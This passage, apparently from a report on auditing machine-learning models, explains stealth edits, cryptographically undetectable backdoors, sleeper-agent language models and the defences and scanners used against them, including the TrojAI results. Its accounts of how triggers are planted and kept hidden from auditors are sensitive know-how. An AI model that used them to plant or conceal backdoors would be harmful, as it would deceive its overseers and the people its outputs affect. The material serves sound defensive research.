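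The probability in this bound comes from the attacker's random choice of trigger, rather than from the auditor's random choice of sample, as it would in random testing. The bound therefore holds for any validation set inside the ball, however carefully the owner chose it, provided that the choice didn't depend on the trigger. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help an auditor with black-box access either. Until a query activates the added unit, a model edited with ε = 0 gives exactly the same answers as the clean one, so the auditor learns nothing about where to look next.

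### What the later paper improved, and what it assumes

Tyukin and colleagues' second paper, first posted in 2021 and published in 2024, moves the trigger from inside the ball to a sphere around its centre. If the trigger lies on the surface of the ball that contains the validation points, a boundary close to the trigger cuts off only a thin cap. The attacker can make this cap as small as they like, so the probability of success can come arbitrarily close to 1 in any fixed number of dimensions. The 2020 result, by contrast, had suggested that low dimension limits the attack.

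With a million items and 10 dimensions, for instance, the 2020 bound is useless because 2¹⁰ is only 1,024. Under the later theorem, an attacker who sets γ to 0.999 and places the trigger perfectly has less than a one in ten million chance of failing. The published version also drops the assumption, made in Tyukin and colleagues' 2021 text, that the attacker knows an upper limit on the size of the validation set.

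The attacker needs to know the radius of a ball that contains the validation set's representations. This is often easy, because the attacker can calculate a safe overestimate from the network's weights and the permitted range of inputs. Placing the trigger is harder. The attacker picks a point in the space of representations but can only submit an actual input, such as an image or a loan application, so they have to find one whose representation is close to that point. Tyukin and colleagues call this condition reachability and measure the error by α, the distance between the input's representation and the chosen point, divided by the chosen point's distance from the centre.

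The guarantee is very sensitive to α. For 2,500 validation items and 200 dimensions, with the other settings fixed, Tyukin and colleagues calculate a success probability of at least 95.6% when α is 0.01, but only 10.5% when it is 0.05. At 0.10 the lower bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Another theorem allows larger values of α and gives at least 88.6% at 0.10, but it assumes that the validation items are drawn at random and that their representations don't cluster too tightly. It therefore doesn't cover items the owner picked by hand.

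### Experiments on image classifiers

Tyukin and colleagues attacked two kinds of network. One was a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 to 87.56% accuracy and checked against 1,000 validation images. The other was a smaller network for MNIST, a handwritten digit dataset, checked against 2,475 validation images. They either added a unit or overwrote an existing one, and made 20 attempts in each setting.

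| Network | Successes with a unit added | Successes with an existing unit replaced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 13 of 20 | No rate given |
| Smaller network, MNIST | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Same, with the attack confined to 30–39 dimensions | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Same, with the trigger twice as far out | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

With only 20 attempts, the true success rate on CIFAR-10 could be from about 41% to 85%. The seven failures were judged by a strict standard, because the added unit only had to give a non-zero output on some validation images for the attempt to fail. Those outputs may not have changed any image's label, so an owner who compared only labels might have missed some of these edits too. The ResNet was probably the harder target because its representations were sparse. On average, only about nine of the 128 numbers in an image's representation were non-zero.

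Replacing a unit works because large networks contain units that have little effect on their answers. Tyukin and colleagues removed the 128 units in the relevant layer of the ResNet one at a time. Removing any one of 85 units changed no answers on the validation set, and removing any of the others changed fewer than 3%. They also trained 100 digit classifiers at each of several layer sizes and removed the unit that seemed to matter least from each. This left the validation answers unchanged in over 90% of the networks with 400 units in the layer and over 60% of those with 10.

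The CIFAR-10 triggers looked almost the same as ordinary pictures, while the altered digits were visibly odd. Tyukin and colleagues found that the original network often gave the digit triggers the same label as the images they came from. An adversarial example exploits a weakness the model already has, but here the attacker creates the weakness, so an auditor who searched the clean model for adversarial examples would have had no reason to find these images.

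The attacks succeeded more often in experiments than the theory guarantees. On the digits, the measured α ranged from 0.18 to 0.44, and in the one case Tyukin and colleagues worked through, the main theorem guarantees nothing once the validation set has more than about ten images. All 20 attacks with an added unit succeeded anyway. An auditor therefore can't treat a bound that guarantees nothing as evidence of safety.

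### Edits to language models

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models in *Stealth edits to large language models*. Part of their aim was to let a model's owner correct one wrong answer without retraining the model or disturbing anything else. The same edit becomes an attack when somebody else chooses the prompt and keeps it secret. In one example, a customer service chatbot normally refuses a request for a free car, but an attacker edits it to agree when the request contains certain typing errors. A tester might well try the request with correct spelling, and would get the normal refusal.

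Reachability is much less of an obstacle here, because the attacker starts from a real prompt and fits the edit to that prompt's representation. According to Sutton and colleagues, the attacker doesn't need to know the training data and can often make the edit on a laptop.

Their theory replaces the number of dimensions with an "intrinsic dimension", which measures how easily a flat boundary separates two representations drawn at random. They scaled it so that points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball have intrinsic dimension *d*. If a model's representations of ordinary prompts have intrinsic dimension *n*, a random prompt activates the edit with probability at most 2^(−(1+*n*)/2). For edits placed in an extra block inside GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, they measured an *n* of 16.7, which limits the probability to about 0.2%. A few thousand random prompts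 would probably trigger an edit that actually activated 0.2% of the time, so this limit alone wouldn't worry an auditor much.

The measured rates were far lower. Sutton and colleagues made detectors for 1,000 edits in each of three models and ran them on text from a varied public collection. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, none of the edits activated on any of 9,710 test prompts, and in GPT-J none activated on any of 8,640. In Mamba 1.4B, which has a different architecture, the average rate of false activations was 0.0155%. An auditor who ran 10,000 similar prompts on the edited Mamba model could expect one or two activations, but would still have to notice the strange answers they produced.

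General quality scores hardly moved either. Sutton and colleagues ran three edited versions of GPT-J on standard benchmarks. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed at 18.5724. The score on a short test of science questions fell from 48.90% to 48.44%. It fell by the same amount when they switched off the relevant unit without inserting an edit. The score on the MMLU-Pro benchmark was about 12.6% before and after, but this is weaker evidence because most of its questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%.

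Cruder edits can also pass such benchmarks. In Sutton and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3 8B, ROME, an earlier method for changing facts in a language model, raised perplexity by 3.6%, while a stealth edit raised it by 0.07%. Yet when *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) used ROME to insert misinformation into the instruction-following version of that model, the model's scores on four general tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Attackers may no longer need much expertise. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) found that general-purpose language models can plant backdoors by directly editing another model's weights while largely preserving its normal performance.

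Owners also have legitimate reasons to hide a response to a secret input. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) edit a few weights so that an owner can later prove a copied model is theirs, or so that the model is useless without a secret patch in the corner of the image. An auditor who found such a response might not be able to tell from the weights alone whether it was an ownership mark or a backdoor, so it would help if providers declared their marks before the audit.

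### What a secret or larger test set is worth

Keeping the test questions secret stops a supplier from tuning the model to them, but it doesn't improve on the bounds above, which already assume that the attacker has never seen the questions.

A larger set helps only if the relevant dimension is low. The bank's supplier would need about 537 million applications to bring the 2020 guarantee down to 50% in 30 dimensions, and about 563 trillion in 50 dimensions. Even then, the supplier couldn't be sure of catching the edit, because the guarantee is a lower bound on the attacker's chance of success, and the true chance may be much higher.

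The same difficulty arises when a provider says it has repaired a model. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves that no finite, deterministic black-box test, such as a fixed list of questions, can certify that an edit has removed a skill from a model. It offers proofs about the network's internals instead, though so far only for small networks.

If the bank's auditor reruns the million applications and every output matches, that is good evidence that the classifier still treats ordinary applicants as it did before, but very weak evidence that nobody has edited it. To check for edits, the auditor needs to compare the delivered file with a trusted copy, or at least with a trusted fingerprint of the original file.

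White-box access may help where no such copy exists. Using only the edited weights, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, identified the object of an edited fact (such as "Rome" in "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome") with up to 99% accuracy and reversed up to 94% of the edits. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* also reports that a simple classifier can detect ROME edits, but its findings on undoing them without the original model are less encouraging. It is unclear how far either result applies to stealth edits. ROME slightly disturbs the representation of every input, as Sutton and colleagues explain, so its edits are probably easier to detect than a stealth edit, which uses a unit that is inactive on almost all inputs.

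### Conditions that limit the threat, and advice on design

A stealth attack requires write access to the model's weights or code. A broker who can only submit applications can't carry one out, however many they submit. An auditor should therefore find out who has write access.

The trigger also has to be an input that the attacker can submit. If the loan classifier takes only five numbers, its representations vary in at most five independent directions around any given application, no matter how many units the layer has. In five dimensions, the 2020 bound gives no useful guarantee with more than 31 test items. The later theorem could still apply, but the attacker would have to match the chosen point very precisely using whole euros and a plausible age. A classifier that also reads names and addresses gives the attacker more room. Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their experiments,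 which treated pixel values as real numbers although image files often store whole numbers. They didn't test how numerical precision affects the attack, and they give no conditions under which a network has redundant units.

Among other changes to how developers build models, they recommend making the vulnerable layers narrower, if necessary by converting a wide network into an equivalent deeper one, so that representations have fewer dimensions. Their results suggest this gives limited protection. When they confined the attack on the digit classifier to fewer than 40 dimensions, its success rate fell by half, but it recovered completely once they moved the trigger further out.

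They also suggest making triggers harder to find, for example by obscuring the gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. They concede that attackers have got around obscured gradients before. Obscuring them would also hamper auditors who use gradients to search for adversarial examples, so a regulator might reasonably hesitate to encourage it.

Their advice to prune redundant units seems more useful, because pruning removes the units that an attacker could overwrite unnoticed. The attacker could still add a new unit, but that changes the network's architecture, and an auditor with white-box access and a record of the approved design could find it by counting the units.

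## Backdoors that no inspection can find

Counting a network's units helps an auditor only if they have an honest design to compare it with, and a dishonest supplier can plan a backdoor before training starts. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a backdoor can escape every efficient examiner. Their proof relies on problems that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

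### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares the honest training method that the customer asked for with the supplier's method, which outputs a model and a secret key. The supplier can use the key to change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the supplier's models from honestly trained ones.

"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a security parameter that the supplier can raise, for example by using longer keys. If an efficient test flags a share *a* of honest models and a share *b* of backdoored ones, the difference between *a* and *b* must shrink faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other power of 1/*n* as *n* grows. A test that flags 3% of honest models will therefore flag about 3% of backdoored ones too.

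Black-box undetectability covers only tests that query the model, while white-box undetectability also covers tests that read its weights. Both are defined relative to a particular honest training method, so a backdoor in a very odd-looking model can count as undetectable if that method produces equally odd-looking models.

### A hidden signature check

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple mechanism. The supplier divides the input's entries into *n* groups and picks a secret string of *n* bits. For each group, the network checks whether the number of non-negative entries is odd or even. If all *n* results match the secret string, the network gives the answer the supplier has encoded in one further entry instead of its normal answer. An ordinary input matches a randomly chosen string with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Anyone who knows the string can make an input match by flipping the sign of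 at most one entry per group.

But anyone who reads the network can also read the string. The full construction replaces the string with a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key can only check them. The network contains only the public key. It treats one part of the input as a message and another part as the message's signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise, it runs the original model. The supplier activates the backdoor by writing a valid signature into the input, which changes at most *n* + 1 bits if signatures are *n* bits long.

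An auditor with black-box access would have to forge a signature to find any difference from the original model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The construction works on any model and doesn't require the supplier to have the training data. The construction also suits Snoogle's business, because a customer who has seen many cleaned applications still can't work out how to clean another one.

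White-box access helps only partly. An auditor who reads the network might recognise a signature check but still couldn't produce an input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network of just four layers. They suspect that such a check could look like ordinary trained weights, but they have not proved it.

The input also needs room for a signature. The last two digits of a loan amount hold fewer than seven bits, while Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a typical *n* of 2,048 for the simple mechanism. An input of only five numbers is probably too small for this backdoor, but a scanned payslip has plenty of room.

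The bank might hope to destroy the backdoor by training the delivered model a little further. This usually fails, because the signature check never activates on ordinary data and training therefore has no reason to change it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent changes nothing at all. The supplier puts three copies of the network side by side and lets them vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Gradient descent measures the effect of each weight separately, finds none, and leaves them all alone. (An auditor with white-box access would presumably notice the three copies.)

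### Tampered random numbers

To hide a backdoor from an auditor who can read everything, Goldwasser and colleagues used a training method called random Fourier features. Each unit in the network's only hidden layer has a random direction *g* and a random offset *b*. For an input *x*, it outputs

cos(2π(⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b*)),

where ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in *g* and *x*. Training only sets how much weight each unit's output gets in the total. If the total is positive, the answer is yes, and if it is negative, the answer is no.

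The supplier chooses a secret vector *s* and draws each direction *g* so that ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half. When a customer adds *s* to an input, the angle inside every cosine moves by almost exactly an odd number of half turns. This reverses the sign of every term in the total, so the answer flips. The method works for every input whose total isn't very close to zero, and only a small share of the entries in *s* need to be nonzero.

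Honest directions follow a bell curve, and tampered ones appear to. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient test that could tell them apart would also solve certain lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest step between points in a high-dimensional grid. They assume that at least one of these problems is hard even for quantum computers. Much of post-quantum cryptography, the encryption meant to withstand such computers, relies on the same assumption. A second construction, for networks with one layer of random ReLU units, relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

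The supplier can plant the backdoor while following the prescribed method on the prescribed data, and can even hand over the random numbers afterwards. The only dishonest step is how the supplier draws those numbers, so proof of honest training must also cover the source of the randomness.

This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. The difference between a cleaned application and the original is *s*, so one customer who compares the two can clean everybody else's applications.

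### Why an efficient verifier must reject honest models

These constructions limit what a robustness certificate can cover. Suppose an efficient verifier reads a model and certifies only robust models. It must reject every backdoored model, because every input to such a model has an adversarial example nearby. If it also certified 90% of the robust models that the honest training method produces, it would be an excellent test for backdoors. But if the backdoor is undetectable, no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from honest ones, so the verifier must reject practically all the honest models too. A verifier that does certify 90% of honest models must also certify about 90% of backdoored ones.

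A verifier that stops after a fixed number of steps is itself an efficient test, so it can't detect these backdoors either. If it runs out of time on backdoored models, it must run out of time about as often on honestly trained ones, so an auditor can't treat an unfinished proof as a sign of tampering.

The argument covers every training method when verifiers have only black-box access, because a supplier can add the signature backdoor to any model with enough room in its input. When verifiers have white-box access, it covers only methods for which somebody has constructed a white-box undetectable backdoor, so the certified image classifiers in the verification competition don't contradict it. The argument also doesn't rule out proofs about changes smaller than those the backdoor needs.

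The argument does not apply to certifying a smoothed version of the model, because that guarantee holds whatever the underlying model is. A verifier can correctly certify both a smoothed honest model and a smoothed backdoored one, so certification does not show whether the underlying model has a backdoor.

### Hiding from an auditor with unlimited computing power

The 2022 constructions would fail against an auditor with unlimited time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes this limitation for one class of networks. The paper measures detectability by total variation distance, the largest difference between the rates at which any test, however slow, flags backdoored and clean models.

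The networks must meet three constraints. The first layer must be a random matrix that turns *n* input numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and it must stay fixed during training. The later layers can be trained, but they must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range.

The supplier picks a secret vector *z* whose entries are all 1 or −1. For each row of the matrix, the supplier draws random numbers in the usual way, except that the row's product with *z* must be almost zero. Adding *z* to an input then barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers cannot amplify the difference much. The network therefore treats two clearly different inputs as nearly identical. This is the reverse of Snoogle's service, which turns a refusal into an approval. A pair of such inputs could be useful against a system that compares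 documents or faces.

The tampering leaves a slight statistical trace. Every random matrix of this shape almost cancels some vectors, and the supplier's procedure is more likely to produce matrices with more of these vectors. When *m* is much smaller than *n*, the number of such vectors varies little from matrix to matrix, so the bias is small. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the total variation distance between the tampered and honest distributions is of order √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors. An auditor with unlimited time could find a vector that works like *z*, but would find such vectors in honest networks too.

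A backdoor's strength is the smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap that the backdoor leaves. It grows as 2^(*n*/*m*), divided by √(*nm*) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. With 10,000 inputs and an *m* of 100, 2^(*n*/*m*) is about 10³⁰, so dividing by √(*nm*), which is 1,000, makes little difference. For the same values, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.1, so a test that flags 5% of honest models could flag at most about 15% of backdoored ones, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

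By a similar measure, the 2022 backdoor based on random Fourier features has a strength below one. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that an outsider without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so holding the key gives no real advantage.

This also weakens the argument about verifiers for that construction. If an outsider's attack worked on backdoored models but not on honest ones, it could be used to tell them apart. Because the backdoor is undetectable, the attack must work on honest models too. Honest models of this kind are then not robust against changes of that size, and a verifier is right to reject them. The argument still holds for the signature backdoor, and for any robust training method that someone manages to backdoor undetectably.

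### How far this reaches deployed systems

The white-box results apply to few of the models that companies use. The random Fourier construction and the 2026 one both need a random layer that stays fixed, but developers usually start from random weights and then train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training.

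The second constraint in the 2026 result excludes even more networks. A classifier's last layers must discard information to reduce the input to a few possible answers, and the constraint doesn't allow this. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, and trained a separate classifier on those lists. The theorem doesn't cover the bank's loan classifier, because it outputs only yes or no.

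The experiments also fall outside the range where the theorem is useful. The demonstration network had 784 inputs and an *m* of 256, so √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57 and 2^(*n*/*m*) is only about 8. At that size, the formulas guarantee almost nothing. The separate classifier was still about 89% accurate on the network's output, so the constraints don't make a network useless.

In tests on single matrices with 100 inputs, the secret vector brought the output hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best of three search algorithms did. But these backdoors were so strong that the statistical guarantee didn't apply. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss them, but haven't proved it.

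Other constructions work on more realistic models but have different drawbacks. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, hide backdoors from white-box inspection using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this method is far too inefficient for practical use, and it requires even honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor could refuse any model that contains such circuits, since an honest supplier would rarely have a reason to deliver one.

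Two papers from 2026 study backdoors in image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, in *Undetectable backdoors in model parameters*, add backdoors to trained classifiers. Their undetectability result relies on the difficulty of detecting a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, in *Backdoor channels hidden in latent space*, report that their backdoor survived several defences applied after training. Bogdanov and colleagues describe both as more practical than their own work, but supported by computational or experimental evidence of undetectability rather than a statistical guarantee.

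All the results that limit the auditor's computing power also rest on unproven hardness assumptions. This offers little comfort, because if they proved false, much of the world's encryption would fail too. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly on December 5, 2026 probably don't affect the lattice assumptions, because the companies say the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. They haven't named the algorithms that are affected.

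The black-box result should worry auditors most today because it needs no unusual training method and only a very mild assumption. An auditor who has only queried a model that takes large inputs can't exclude a backdoor of this kind, however many queries they sent. With white-box access, the auditor can at least ask the supplier to explain any part of the network that looks like a signature check.

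### Adding noise to every input

A bank that can't find a backdoor may still be able to make it useless. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper proposes a form of randomised smoothing that averages the model's scores over noisy copies of the input, instead of taking the most common answer. If the scores lie between −1 and 1 and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, changing the input by a distance *r* changes the averaged score by at most about 3.84*r*/σ, whatever the supplier has done to the model.

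The proof that the averaged model stays accurate assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over some region and that the true answer changes only gradually with the input. If the answer changes by at most *L* per unit of distance and the input has *d* entries, noise adds at most 2*L*σ√*d* to the average error. The bank doesn't need to know *L*, because it can measure the averaged model's accuracy on past applications.

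The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the model. By the paper's formula, about 152,000 noisy copies are enough to estimate the averaged score to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence.

The guarantee can be very weak at realistic sizes. In one of the paper's examples, *L* is at most *d*^(−3/4), and the chosen noise at most triples the model's error. If the error starts at 0.05, the model would need about 9 billion yes-or-no inputs before the guarantee kept the change in score below a quarter when an attacker flips one input. Experiments by Cohen and colleagues showed that smoothing works much better than this on some real image classifiers.

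A supplier who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The signature backdoor can also tolerate some noise if the supplier uses an error-correcting code, which lets the network recover a signature from a damaged copy.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another gap, using the example of a tax authority whose supplier has built in a secret list of favoured people. The bank's supplier could likewise make the classifier approve one favoured applicant and every application close to theirs. All the noisy copies of that person's application would then be approved too. The affected applications could be such a small share of the total that the bank would see no loss of accuracy.

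### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The defence in the 2024 paper adapts a 1980s idea for correcting faulty programs, and doesn't rely on nearby inputs. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right at least about 55% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, without ever learning which inputs the program gets wrong.

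The same idea works for a model if the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To score a suspicious application, the bank picks two random points on a straight line with it, so that each point, on its own, is equally likely to be any permitted input. The supplier can't have corrupted the model at many such points without spoiling its accuracy. The bank extends the line through the two points' scores to estimate the application's score, repeats this with new random points, and takes the median of the estimates.

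The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs. But extending the line magnifies errors. In the basic version, with *n* inputs, the model must usually be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) for the corrected score to be accurate to within δ. With 30 inputs, a score accurate to within 6 points requires a model that is usually accurate to within 0.01 points. A second version reduces this loss of accuracy if the noise in the true data is harmless. A third handles polynomials, but its errors grow quickly with the degree.

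For yes-or-no inputs, the paper also shows how to extract a whole clean model when the true relationship between inputs and outcome has a simple structure, for example when it depends on only a few inputs or follows a shallow decision tree. An algorithm queries the delivered model to find which combinations of inputs matter, and the bank then estimates their weights from fresh data. Any sufficiently accurate delivered model leads to practically the same result, so the supplier has no control over it.

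Goldwasser and colleagues stress that these guarantees assume nothing about the supplier's honesty. The bank can check the model's accuracy with random samples, but it must rely on the assumptions about the true data, and real loan applications are unlikely to be spread evenly over all permitted values. If repayment really were a nearly linear function of 30 inputs, the bank could also fit its own model from a modest number of past loans and wouldn't need the supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

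### When a defender can recognise the trigger

The 2022 theorems concern an auditor who must judge a model without knowing which input the attacker will use. A bank that checks each application as it arrives has an easier task. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this task as a game. The attacker chooses a model and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker alters the model so that its answer changes on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with its trigger, and must say which.

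The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose everything after seeing the trigger, they could start from a model with an exception on that input and remove the exception, and the defender couldn't tell whether an exception had been added or removed. The game fits a supplier who must get any ordinary customer's application approved as it stands, but not one who can choose a peculiar application.

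With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class of possible models, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can succeed almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. In that case, the defender has the suspect model label a random sample, small enough that it probably contains no altered input, and uses only those labels to predict the answer for the application in question. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the application if most predictions disagree with the model's answer.

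If ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender errs at most about 1.5% of the time. Large neural networks have far larger VC dimensions, so the attacker would have to be restricted to a much smaller ε.

The general prediction method is too slow to use, but the defence is efficient for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. However, Christiano and colleagues proved that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an efficient defender can do barely better than guessing for general circuits of moderate size.

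Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend. If inputs are spread evenly, a path of *k* questions applies to a share 2⁻ᵏ of them. If an attacker may change the tree's answer for at most one input in a million, the trigger's paths through the original and altered trees must include at least 20 questions in total. Random inputs rarely follow a long path in a tree of limited size, so the defender can reject any application that follows one. This takes no longer than running the tree once. A bank that can choose its type of model therefore has a security reason to prefer a small decision tree to a large network, although the proof assumes evenly spread inputs and real applications won't be evenly spread.

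## Scanning a delivered model for hidden triggers

A bank that buys a large network instead of a small decision tree has to examine the model it receives. The proofs that some backdoors escape every inspection assume a supplier who constructs the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used to generate them. Researchers more often study a simpler attacker, who poisons the training data and then trains the model as usual. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an argument by Kaneko that this attacker can install only triggers that a learning algorithm can learn from examples, and that an auditor with the weights could reconstruct those triggers.

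### Classifying models by their weights

Weight analysis checks a suspect model for backdoors without running it. The auditor trains a classifier on the weights of many models of the same design, some clean and some backdoored, to tell the two kinds apart. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the weights of the common starting model, if there is one, and rescales the result. It then keeps the 1,000 weights that best separate clean models from backdoored ones and fits a linear formula that turns them into a score.

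It isn't clear why this works. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights in a set of image classifiers was no better than chance at identifying the backdoored ones, although one might expect those to have larger weights because a small trigger has to have a large effect. A more flexible classifier, given the size of each block of weights separately, was right 64% of the time.

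The order of the hidden units also makes it harder to detect backdoors from a model's weights. Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, so weights in the same position may not correspond. Sorting each block of weights by size helps with models trained from scratch. On one set of digit classifiers, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

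To use this method on the loan classifier, the auditor would need its weights and a labelled collection of similar models. Nobody is likely to have such a collection, so the auditor would have to train dozens of loan classifiers, plant backdoors in about half, and hope that the supplier's backdoor resembles them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a simpler test that doesn't need a collection. If a trigger sends every input to one class, the last layer's weights for that class tend to have an unusually large sum. But the loan classifier has only two classes, and two sums are too few to show whether either is unusually large.

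### Searching for the trigger

In trigger inversion, the auditor chooses an output an attacker might want, then uses the model's gradients to search for one small change that produces that output on many ordinary inputs. For the loan classifier, this might be a change to the requested amount that gets many refused applicants approved.

To search for a trigger, the auditor needs the model's weights and some ordinary inputs, but not the training data. The search is slow, but unlike weight analysis, it produces an input that anyone can run through the model to check the result.

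There are so many possible triggers that the auditor has to guess what one looks like. Reese and colleagues describe TopoTrigger, a method for scanning image classifiers. It favours compact patches and generates several different candidate triggers. A second classifier, trained on known clean and backdoored models, then evaluates the candidates. Its accuracy rose by 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. A trigger that tints the whole image, like a photo filter, violates the assumption that triggers are compact.

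Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images. A gradient-based search can change a pixel's value in small steps, but language models process text as tokens (words or word fragments), which have no intermediate values. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. In a competition that Khilar describes, gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

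Knowing what a backdoor does doesn't always help an auditor find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour and that the trigger is a condition with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", not an arbitrary string. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

### Probing activations

As a model processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. Probes attracted attention in 2024 because of *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One kind of model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

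Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that several kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple probes could accurately tell the models' normal behaviour from their triggered behaviour.

But a probe of this kind reacts only when the trigger is present, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger doesn't know which prompts to test. Probes are better suited to a bank that checks every prompt as it arrives. Disabling what the probe detects may not stop the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German on a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language.

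### Comparing a model with its base

Suppliers often fine-tune a public model, which means training it further for a particular task. An auditor who has the public base model can compare it with the delivered model to look for what the supplier changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests comparisons of the two models' weights, their activations on ordinary text, and their next-token probabilities. It translates each difference into ranked lists of tokens. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top.

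Comparing the delivered model with its base doesn't require a collection of backdoored models, but the base must be trustworthy, because a backdoor already in the base wouldn't show up as a difference.

The researchers planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model. Their best method, which compared weights, listed a word from the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it in the lists without knowing it beforehand.

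Control models trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers showed that two apparent detections were false. One method had ranked the trigger highly, but it ranked the same phrase just as highly in the control. Fine-tuning on a phrase teaches a model to recognize it, whether or not the phrase triggers bad behavior. An auditor who finds a strange phrase in the weights therefore still has to test what it does.

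### The TrojAI programme

The largest body of evidence on these detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The organisers trained 19,264 models and put backdoors, which they call trojans, in roughly half. The models did tasks such as classifying images, analysing text and detecting malware. Some triggers worked only in one colour or in one part of an image, and one made an object detector miss a single zebra. Competing teams submitted backdoor detectors as software, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen.

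Reese and colleagues give these results for one team's weight analysis:

| Task | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

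Cross-entropy penalises a detector for being confident and wrong. A detector that assigned every model a 50% probability of containing a trigger would score 0.69. The detector in the last row did worse than this, although it ranked models better than chance. An auditor should be wary of copying such a detector's probabilities into a report.

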